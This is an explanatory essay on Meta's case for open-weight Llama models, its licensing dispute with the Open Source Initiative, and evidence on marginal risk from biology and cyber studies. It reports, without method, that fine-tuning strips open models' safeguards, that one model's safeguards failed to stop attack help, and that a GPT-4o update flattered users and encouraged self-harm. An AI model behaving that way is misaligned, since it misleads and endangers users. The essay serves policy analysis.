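# Meta's case that open-weight American models should lead AI, and its turn to closed frontier models

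## What is an open-weight model, and what had Meta released by mid-2024?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's outputs. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through the developer's products or through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers.

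Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began releasing a series of downloadable models called Llama in 2023. In 2024 its leaders argued in public that such releases made AI safer and served the United States. The main speakers were Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive; Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom; and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist and a pioneer of neural networks. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he can set company policy on his own. On 12 October 2026, Meta announced its most capable models so far in the post *Muse Wonder* (2026). It did not release their weights, and offered access through its API and its own products. Three days later, it released the weights of a weaker model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most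 Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

### What a downloader holds

Llama is a large language model, which is essentially a long calculation. Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into numbers and combines those numbers with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In symbols, the model computes P(y | x, θ), the probability of a next token y given the text so far, x, and the weights, θ.

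Training sets θ. The developer starts from random values, runs the calculation over a vast quantity of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Later rounds of training get the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, but they are stored in files that a person can copy like any others.

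The simplest use of those files is to run the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point to healthcare and finance, where an organisation may want to use a model without giving confidential records to its developer. The obstacle is hardware, because the weights have to fit in memory. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, runs on two Apple desktop computers that have up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model would fill about 816 of those 1,024 gigabytes. People without such machines can rent them, or pay a hosting company such as Together AI, which offers the model through its own API. So an open-weight model may well have an API, and often several competing ones, and its developer doesn't need to run any of them.

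Researchers want the weights so they can see the intermediate numbers a model computes for a given input and work out how a small change in any weight would change the output. Much of the research on how models work internally, and some on their security, depends on this. But Kapoor and colleagues note that the weights alone do not show what was in the training data, so checking whether a bias came from the data requires the data itself, which developers of open models do not commonly publish.

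Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a university on a language that the original developer neglected, at a small fraction of the original training cost. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that the developer put in. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse techniques meant to make open models resist harmful fine-tuning. Filters that screen requests or answers are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that a downloader can leave out.

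Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer collects the strong model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to give similar answers, which can transfer a good part of the skill at much lower cost. An API customer can do this without the weights, but the company that runs the API can notice a suspicious number of questions and close the account. Someone who downloads the weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows without being monitored, and can also see the probabilities the model assigned to every possible next token.

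An API customer supplies x and receives y but never holds θ. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives examples of how large laboratories had restricted access: DeepMind kept its Chinchilla model entirely private, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 through APIs, which let them exclude users and put safety filters between the user and the model. Customers cannot remove the filters. They also cannot keep using an old version once the company retires it, which is a nuisance for scientists who need to repeat an experiment. Customers can sometimes fine-tune a model through an API (OpenAI permitted this for GPT-3.5 in January 2024), but the company sets the methods and the price.

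### Why a release cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could withdraw it by going back to the previous version, because every copy in use ran on servers that OpenAI controlled or could direct. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but anyone could have kept the old one.

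A developer keeps some influence over a model after releasing it. It can ask the large download sites and hosting companies to stop offering the model, which may reduce ordinary use considerably because many users never run anything on their own hardware. Hosting companies also know which models their customers run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. None of this affects copies already on private disks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the owners of those copies can share them over peer-to-peer networks, which send files directly between users and have no central server to shut down. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), rules out any "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that a developer has to deal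 with whatever it wants to check or prevent before it publishes the model.

Meta released its first Llama model (then spelled LLaMA) in February 2023, for research only and only to applicants it had approved. Within weeks the weights were circulating on peer-to-peer networks, and people Meta had never approved could run the model. Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that restrictions on who may use published weights are very hard to enforce.

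### Llama 2 and the words "open source"

With Llama 2, launched on 18 July 2023 with Microsoft as a partner, Meta stopped trying to choose its users one by one and permitted commercial use. Zuckerberg presented the launch as open source, a term for software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a researcher or a small company could download the model, alter it and build products on it without paying. But Meta attached conditions that open-source software does not carry.

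The best-known restriction in the licence applied to companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in June 2023, the month before the release. They had to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. Since only that month counted, a start-up that grew past 700 million users later would have stayed within the ordinary terms. The clause therefore affected companies that were already very large, including some of Meta's direct competitors. Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals, in an article that also discussed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

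Meta also barred every licensee from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which ruled out distillation into a competing system. Licensees had to follow an acceptable use policy that listed forbidden purposes. On Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, Meta required people to share their contact details before downloading the files.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected the same month in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It argued that the licence fails two points of the definition. Point 5 bars discrimination against persons or groups, but the 700-million clause treats some companies worse than others. Point 6 bars discrimination against fields of endeavour, but the acceptable use policy forbids certain purposes, including uses in critical infrastructure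 and with controlled substances.

The initiative objected even to a ban on harmful uses because, it argued, nobody can know in advance what a technology will turn out to be good for. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because no licence prohibited those uses, and some of the areas restricted by Meta's policy might also hold uses of great benefit to society. Even a requirement to obey the law raises difficulties when laws differ between countries or are unjust. The initiative did not dispute that Meta might want to limit what competitors did with Llama, but it asked the company to stop using the term "open source" for a licence that did so.

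The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) was harsher, accusing Meta of "open source washing" a proprietary model. It quoted the venture capitalist Erica Brescia, who asked whether Meta and Microsoft were deliberately challenging the definition of open source.

The Open Source Initiative was plainly right by the software definition, since the two clauses it named are enough to fail the licence. Whether that definition was the right test is less clear. The initiative itself had doubts about applying the term to a language model, which consists of several different things. Source code is the text that programmers write and can read. Weights are closer to the finished program, because a user can run and modify them but cannot see from them how the developer made the model. On that view, even a licence with no restrictions would leave out the training data and training code, which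 are the parts that correspond to source code. The Open Source AI Definition, which the initiative completed in October 2024, therefore requires developers to allow free use, give detailed information about the training data, and publish the complete code used to train and run the system. In a later post, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the initiative wrote that there was no need to apply the new definition to Llama, since the Llama 3 licences still failed the old one.

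The term "open-weight" avoids most of this dispute. Kapoor and colleagues similarly define an open foundation model as one whose weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds data and code or restricts use. Llama 2 easily meets that definition. Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative were both co-authors, so people from both sides of the dispute could accept the narrower description. Meta continued to say "open source" in its statements, generally meaning open-weight.

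Kapoor and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations, which gives developers a legal reason to call their models open. For a university laboratory or a firm of fifty people, Llama 2 differed little from open-source software. But the largest technology companies had to ask Meta for permission to use it, and Meta could refuse. Meta had therefore kept some control over a technology that it described as open to all.

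### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, according to the release table in SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, and Llama 3.1 in July. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights, and Meta presented it as a match for the best closed models. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* kept the acceptable use policy and the 700-million threshold, now counted in the month before the new release, but removed the ban on using the model's outputs to improve other language models. The license therefore allowed developers to distil Llama 3.1 into different models, which made the release much more useful to other model developers.

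A week later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, published its recommendations on such models. NTIA (2024) called them "open-weight" and advised the government to monitor them without restricting them. With Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg had also made a promise about later models. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* reported that he said Meta's AI could become the industry standard only if its models were open "generation after generation", and that he expected the following year's models to be among the best in the industry.

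## What did Meta's leaders argue in 2024?

Zuckerberg made the case in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. He argued that open models were good for developers, for Meta and for the world. On 4 November, Clegg addressed Washington more directly in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He announced that Meta was offering Llama to US government agencies, including those working on defence, and argued that the world would adopt an open standard for AI and that this standard should be American. Zuckerberg made most of the argument about safety, and Clegg made most of the one about standards.

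Yann LeCun presented an early version of the case to the US Senate's intelligence committee in September 2023 (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta wanted to build general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, and "open source it responsibly" (reported by VentureBeat).

### The comparison with Linux

Zuckerberg began his letter with the history of operating systems. Large technology companies once developed their own closed versions of Unix, and few people expected anything else to match them. Linux, a free alternative, spread at first because developers could change it and it cost less. Over time it became more advanced and more secure than the closed versions, and it now runs most cloud servers and, inside Android, most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to go the same way. By his account, Llama 2 had matched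 only an older generation of closed models, while Llama 3.1 competed with the best. In January 2025 he told investors that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead", according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

His advice to developers followed from the comparison. A company that built on Llama could alter the model and keep it, and if Zuckerberg was right, most other developers would eventually support the same system. Meta's own reasons were similar. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that he did not want to get access to AI through a competitor, according to Daily Maverick's *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024).

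The history of Linux explains why developers might adopt Llama better than it explains why Llama would overtake closed models. Linux improved because programmers anywhere could send in changes, which its maintainers merged into the version everyone used. People who download Llama can improve their own copies, but Meta trains each new generation, and Zuckerberg said the computing for the Llama 3 models cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

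In the comments under LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), an item about the letter on a news site for Linux developers, one reader noticed the difference and described Llama as a project "which only they can train". LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that thousands of people had suggested improvements to Llama 2. Those suggestions help Meta, but they don't pay for a training run. Other Linux contributors could carry on from the same code if the project lost its largest corporate sponsor, but if Meta stopped releasing models, Llama's users would have only the last version until they found another company to pay for the next.

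### Scrutiny and the balance of power

For the safety argument, Zuckerberg divided harm into two kinds. Unintentional harm includes bad medical advice and, in more speculative cases, a system that pursues a goal in ways nobody wanted. Intentional harm is misuse. His answer to unintentional harm was the scrutiny argument, which has four steps:

1. An AI system can cause harm that the people running it did not intend.
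2. Developers can correct a fault once somebody has found it.
3. Many more people can look for faults in an open model than in a closed one.
4. Therefore open models will cause less unintentional harm.

He drew his evidence from software, writing in a line quoted by TIME, "Historically, open-source software has been more secure for this reason." LeCun had similarly told the senators that more people would be able to test an open model and find its vulnerabilities, and that an open community could then deal with them. The argument carries over from software to AI only if outsiders can find a model's faults from its weights, roughly as programmers find mistakes in code, and if corrections reach copies that the developer no longer controls.

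On misuse, Zuckerberg started from marginal risk. Developers train models largely on public information, so he thought the right question was whether a model helped a criminal more than a search engine would. He accepted that the answer might change, and that individuals might one day use AI to devise harms they could not have found online. The balance-of-power argument deals with that future:

1. Governments and large institutions have more computing power than individual criminals and small groups.
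2. If everyone has "similar generations of models", those with more computing power can stop those with less.
3. Open release gives everyone similar generations of models.
4. Therefore wide release lets large institutions keep small bad actors in check.

The second step is true in a simple model, but in that model the defenders don't need parity. Suppose that a side's strength rises with the generation of its AI and with its computing power. Defenders with more computing power than the attackers are stronger if both sides have the same generation of AI, and stronger still if the defenders' AI is newer. A government that buys access to the best closed model, while criminals use an older open one, is better placed than a government whose opponents have the same model. Parity could still help a small bank or hospital that relies on open models for its defence.

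Zuckerberg's own example was also about superiority. He compared the balance of power to the way Meta polices its social networks. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview published on 18 April 2024, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta fought misinformation by building AI systems "smarter than the adversarial ones". He called the struggle against foreign interference in elections an arms race, which he thought Meta was winning because its systems improved faster. Meta also owned the networks and could remove whatever its systems found, whereas a government has no comparable control over where criminals use a downloaded model.

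Giving everyone similar models would protect better against another danger, that one government or company would have far stronger AI than anyone else. This danger worried Zuckerberg more. He told Patel that he stayed up at night worrying that an untrustworthy actor would have the strongest system, and that concentrating AI might be as dangerous as spreading it widely. He thought the best protection was good open AI that became the standard and "in a lot of ways can become the leader".

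LeCun put it more bluntly in a January 2024 interview with TIME, saying he wanted to open the technology as widely as possible so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He didn't explain why bad actors would trail when they could download the same weights, though he may have assumed, like Zuckerberg, that they would have fewer people and less computing power.

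Both men described a contest that the better AI wins. That is plausible for computer security, where a stronger system can look for the holes in a network before a weaker one finds them. Patel asked what would happen if biological weapons were different. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg replied, and he suggested that developers could leave some knowledge out of a model's training. This was a significant concession, because a stronger model may not help a government much if a disease spreads faster than factories can produce a vaccine.

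### Espionage and the lead over China

China has the computing power that small groups lack, so the balance-of-power argument does not cover it. Some people in Washington wanted American companies to close their models for that reason. Zuckerberg answered with the espionage argument:

1. Closing a model keeps it from China only if the developer can prevent theft.
2. America's adversaries are good at espionage, the weights of a model fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are poorly prepared to stop a thief.
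3. So China would probably get the leading closed models anyway.
4. American start-ups, universities and small businesses would not.
5. Therefore closing models would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage without keeping the technology from China.

He added that the American economy thrives on open and decentralised innovation, so locking models down would make the country less likely to lead. In a Bloomberg interview reported by The Express Tribune, he said a perpetual lead of six or eight months over China was a reasonable goal, but staying five or ten years ahead was not. He said even a lead of some months could "compound" into a clear advantage.

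It isn't obvious how the US could keep a six-month lead by publishing its best models as soon as they are ready. LeCun had argued in his testimony that Americans would improve open models faster than their adversaries could obtain them and build on them. The lead would then consist of skill, hardware and the next model in training. Zuckerberg also wanted the leading companies to work closely with the US government and its allies, so that the US and its allies could use new advances first. The argument is coherent, but it requires American developers to gain more from an American open model than Chinese developers do, and neither man showed that they would.

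The timing of a theft also matters. Keeping a model closed gains the developer nothing if spies take it within days, but it preserves the whole lead that Zuckerberg thought realistic if they need six months. He argued that theft was easy, but that doesn't mean it would always be quick.

### Access for everyone else

The argument for wide access concerns people who will never train a large model themselves:

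1. People will increasingly depend on AI for their work and for information.
2. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models.
3. If those companies keep the weights, they decide what everyone else can build.
4. Anyone who has the weights can adapt a model to their own purposes.
5. Therefore open release spreads the benefits of AI, and power over it, more widely.

LeCun made the fullest argument. He expected AI assistants to replace search engines and become, as he told TIME, "the repository of all human knowledge". He also thought an unbiased assistant was impossible, because people disagree about what counts as bias. In his conversation with Fridman in March 2024, he therefore proposed having many different assistants, just as democracies have many newspapers. A few companies would train the expensive base models, and governments, charities, firms and groups of citizens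 would fine-tune them in different ways.

LeCun gave examples from India, Senegal and France. The founder of Infosys, an Indian technology company, was paying for a project to make Llama 2 work in all 22 of India's official languages. A former colleague of LeCun's was working on models for Senegal's local languages so that people there could get medical information, because the country has very few doctors for its population. LeCun also said the French government would not accept three companies on the American west coast controlling its citizens' "digital diet".

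Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the founder of the music service Spotify, applied this argument to Europe in *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (2024), which The Economist first published on 21 August. They wrote that open models created a level playing field, and that Europe could gain more than most because it had more open-source developers than the United States, but that inconsistent regulation was holding it back. Privacy regulators had told Meta to delay training on the public posts of European adults, and Zuckerberg and Ek complained that the regulators could not agree on how the law applied. They accepted rules against known harms but opposed "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms".

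That distinction is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but harder to defend for open weights. According to the article, Meta would not release its upcoming image-understanding Llama model in the EU because of the legal uncertainty. This weakens the article's promise of independence, since Europeans could keep the models they had downloaded but still depended on Meta for the next one.

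### Clegg's claim about standards

Clegg's post contains little of this reasoning about safety. His subject was which country's technology the rest of the world would build on. One step in the argument, the fourth below, is implied more than stated:

1. As open models improve and spread, a global open standard is likely to emerge, as it did with Linux and Android.
2. This will happen "whether the United States engages or not", and China is among the countries investing heavily in open models of their own.
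3. Manufacturing, finance and infrastructure around the world will come to rest on the standard.
4. The country whose models become the standard can shape the values it carries.
5. Therefore it is in the interest of the United States and other democracies that American open models prevail.

LeCun had said something similar to the senators in 2023. He told them that an open model that an industry could build on would create a standard, much as the internet had in 1992, and that the United States should lead so that the basic models "represent and share our values". Clegg argued that if a standard is coming anyway, the US government cannot prevent it by restricting American models, and would only let a rival set it. He hoped for a "virtuous circle" in which the United States kept its technological edge while access to AI spread across the world.

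Clegg's post uses the word "standard" in two senses. One is a product that many companies build on, such as Linux or Android. The other is a rule of conduct, as when he wanted the American standard to rest on "high standards of openness, transparency and accountability". A product can become popular without meeting those rules. Anyone who downloads Llama can train it to give different answers. LeCun welcomed this because it allowed France, India and Senegal to have AI that reflected their own cultures and values. But the easier it is for other people to change a model's values, the less reason there is to expect American values to spread with it. Some American influence would probably remain, since many users never alter a model and many developers would write their tools for the American version.

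Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, read Clegg's post as also an attempt to establish Meta's version of the term "open source" as the correct one. Meyer counted 13 uses of the term in the body of the post, and the Open Source Initiative had just completed a definition of open-source AI that Llama did not meet. On that reading, the "U.S. open source standards" that Clegg hoped to establish were partly Meta's own licensing terms. This is an inference, since Clegg did not mention the dispute, but the timing supports it.

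### Does an open model have to lead?

Neither Zuckerberg nor Clegg proved that the world's best AI model has to be open. Several of their arguments apply nearly as well to a good open model that is somewhat behind the best.

Wide access is the clearest example of a benefit that doesn't require a leading model. The Indian language project used Llama 2, which Zuckerberg himself said was a generation behind the best closed models. In another of LeCun's examples, a publisher that wants customers to be able to ask questions about its books needs a competent model that it can train on private data. Start-ups and universities could also do a great deal with a model that was six months old. The scrutiny argument doesn't require a leading model either, because outsiders can examine whatever a company releases. However, they would miss faults that appear only in stronger systems, which matters more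 as the gap between those systems and the released models grows.

The espionage argument, by contrast, applies most strongly to the best model. If Chinese spies can take any closed model they want, they will want the most capable one, so an American company gains nothing by releasing only its second best. Even so, it doesn't follow that an open model must be ahead of the closed ones.

The phrase "similar generations of models" implies that open models must be near the frontier. People who rely on them would be exposed if a hostile state or an untrustworthy company had something much better. Zuckerberg never said how large a gap "similar" allowed. His remarks about China suggest that he should have wanted a small one, since he believed that a lead of a few months could compound. If that is true between countries, it is presumably also true between closed and open models, and an open model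 that starts slightly behind may fall further back each year. If such leads do not compound, an open model can safely lag, but then America's lead of six or eight months over China matters less than he claimed.

Clegg's argument depended on a different kind of lead, over other countries' open models. He wanted American open models to "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere", and closed models could stay ahead without weakening his case. Linux won its first users by being cheap and adaptable while the closed versions of Unix were more advanced. An American open model could become the standard in the same way if developers preferred it to the Chinese alternatives. How good it had to be would then depend largely on what Chinese companies released. If they published models close to the frontier, American companies would have to do the same.

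So the two texts support a demand that American open models beat foreign open models and stay reasonably close to the best closed ones. Zuckerberg's hope went further. He wanted Llama to lead the whole field, because he expected AI to repeat the history of Linux.

### The condition Zuckerberg stated in April 2024

Three months before the letter, Zuckerberg told Patel that he was strongly in favour of open source but had not "committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would keep a model closed if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. LeCun had also allowed for exceptions in 2023, when he told the senators that not every model "can or should be open sourced". He sounded more confident in January 2024, when TIME asked whether Meta's approach would still be right as its models neared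 human-level intelligence and he answered that, to a first approximation, it would.

Patel asked Zuckerberg for an example of such a change. Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract, but said that any product can behave badly and that the test was whether Meta could mitigate the behaviour. Patel pointed out that the usual mitigation is fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can reverse. He imagined a future model that could look at a failed smallpox sample and explain what to change. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to remove the safeguards and that this was "an issue", then turned to the danger of concentrated AI.

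Zuckerberg's two concerns are hard to reconcile for a model that changed in kind. Such a model would be the most dangerous one to publish, but it would also give its owner the greatest advantage over everyone else. Zuckerberg had just told Patel that it was "probably also pretty bad" for one institution to have much more powerful AI than the rest, and Meta would be that institution if it built such a model and kept it to itself.

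Patel also suggested that Meta commit in writing, as other laboratories had, to which capabilities would stop a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was focusing on harms such as violence and fraud, which he expected to matter most for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after it. His July letter described testing models before release, but again named no capability that would make Meta hold one back. He had also given Patel a commercial condition. When asked whether Meta would publish a model that had cost $10 billion if it were entirely safe, he said, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

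## Does releasing the weights make AI safer?

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that outside scrutiny of open models would reduce unintentional harm, and that the balance of power would contain any misuse beyond what a search engine already allows. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* repeated the second claim in 2026, calling that balance "the foundation of safety".

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

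Researchers who have the weights can look inside a model, alter it and run it without the developer's filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 study that used unfiltered models to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes R1 as comparable to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Casper and colleagues credit the release with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, citing work by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, also needs weights for some of its safety research, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

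Outsiders can sometimes find a model's faults without its weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing that fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards used the fine-tuning APIs of closed models. The evaluators who found that GPT-4o flattered its users and encouraged self-harm didn't have its weights either. Still, Zuckerberg was right that more people can look for more kinds of fault in an open model. The comparison with open-source software no longer holds once someone has found a fault.

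A programmer who finds a mistake in source code can usually point to the line, explain what is wrong and send in a correction. A language model has no such line, because its answers depend on billions of numbers at once. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it hard to remove or substantially change knowledge a model has already absorbed. An outsider might show that Llama gives bad advice about a medicine without knowing which weights to change. Meta would then have to train the model further and check that the new training hadn't made something else worse.

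The corrected version also has to reach people who already have the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some of them may have built products that inherited its flaws.

Ordinary software has this problem too, since many people run old versions of Linux. A hospital whose model makes mistakes about drug doses will probably install the corrected version after hearing about the fault, but a criminal who likes the old version's answers will keep it. According to the same report, attackers can also study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Closed-model companies would be more likely to notice this search if it took place on their own servers.

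So scrutiny works best against the kind of harm Zuckerberg applied it to, where the user and the developer both want the fault fixed. Much of the benefit probably comes with the next model, because the developer can use what outsiders learned from the last one. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports a similar argument by Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2026. A manager at Anthropic had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", and Gilbert replied that people can fix vulnerabilities they can see. He was talking about businesses that secure their own systems and so have a strong reason to install the fix.

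### Marginal risk

Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine is a simple argument about marginal risk, the expected harm that releasing a model adds beyond the harm expected without the release. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline. Zuckerberg used information on the internet, but one can also use a closed model behind an API or the open models people have already downloaded.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk:

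1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong.

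Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases. For the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find vulnerabilities. They said their judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in AI would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

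In the second case, sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a phone and share it with people who have no technical skill. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that open weights can enable serious harm beyond what older tools allowed, and that developers can do very little about it after release. It isn't evidence against Llama, which is a language model rather than an image generator.

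The US government used the same concept in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments. The NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It asked the government to track how long open models took to match the capabilities of closed ones, and to be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It acknowledged that under this approach, the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability, which would be too late for a model with open weights.

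Marginal risk can also be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose every new open model made some attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Fourteen releases would nearly double the chance of success, because 1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98. Each model also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every developer can truthfully claim to have added very little risk.

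According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluators still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models in November 2026.

### A trial against the search engine

One experiment made this comparison, with a control group that almost exactly matched Zuckerberg's baseline. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the ordinary internet, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence,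 using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no teacher.

The trial used closed models, but ran them without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. This makes it relevant to open models, whose users can leave such classifiers out.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average, even when they did not finish. Of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with AI than without it.

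So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

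This effect is much smaller than the models' test scores would suggest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. But experts write those test questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

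Judged by Zuckerberg's search-engine test, the trial's result is fairly reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. It is much less reassuring about trained biologists, who took no part in the trial and who can tell which of a model's suggestions are good and make use of them. The models have also improved since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far should not count as evidence of safety. That seems slightly too strong, because the absence is some evidence about the models that people have had for a while, though very weak evidence about much stronger ones.

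### Cyber attacks and the time to prepare

Someone following a model's instructions for growing cells still needs manual skill, whereas a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. Better test scores should therefore translate into real capability more directly in cyberattacks than in biology.

AISI compared the hacking skills of open and closed models in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to a specialist with more than ten years' experience. It also tested the models in simulated company networks, one of which required a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimated that this chain would take a human expert around 20 hours.

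On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 in the network. AISI concluded that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

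The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run in the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The balance-of-power argument relies on attackers having little computing power, but they don't need much if an attempt costs a dollar or two.

AISI cautioned that it had used only a few simulated networks, that these had no active defenders, and that it had not tried hard to get the best out of the open models. Other estimates suggest a similar gap, however. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were about to be released, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind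 the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Later that year, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated for the research organisation Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 had matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

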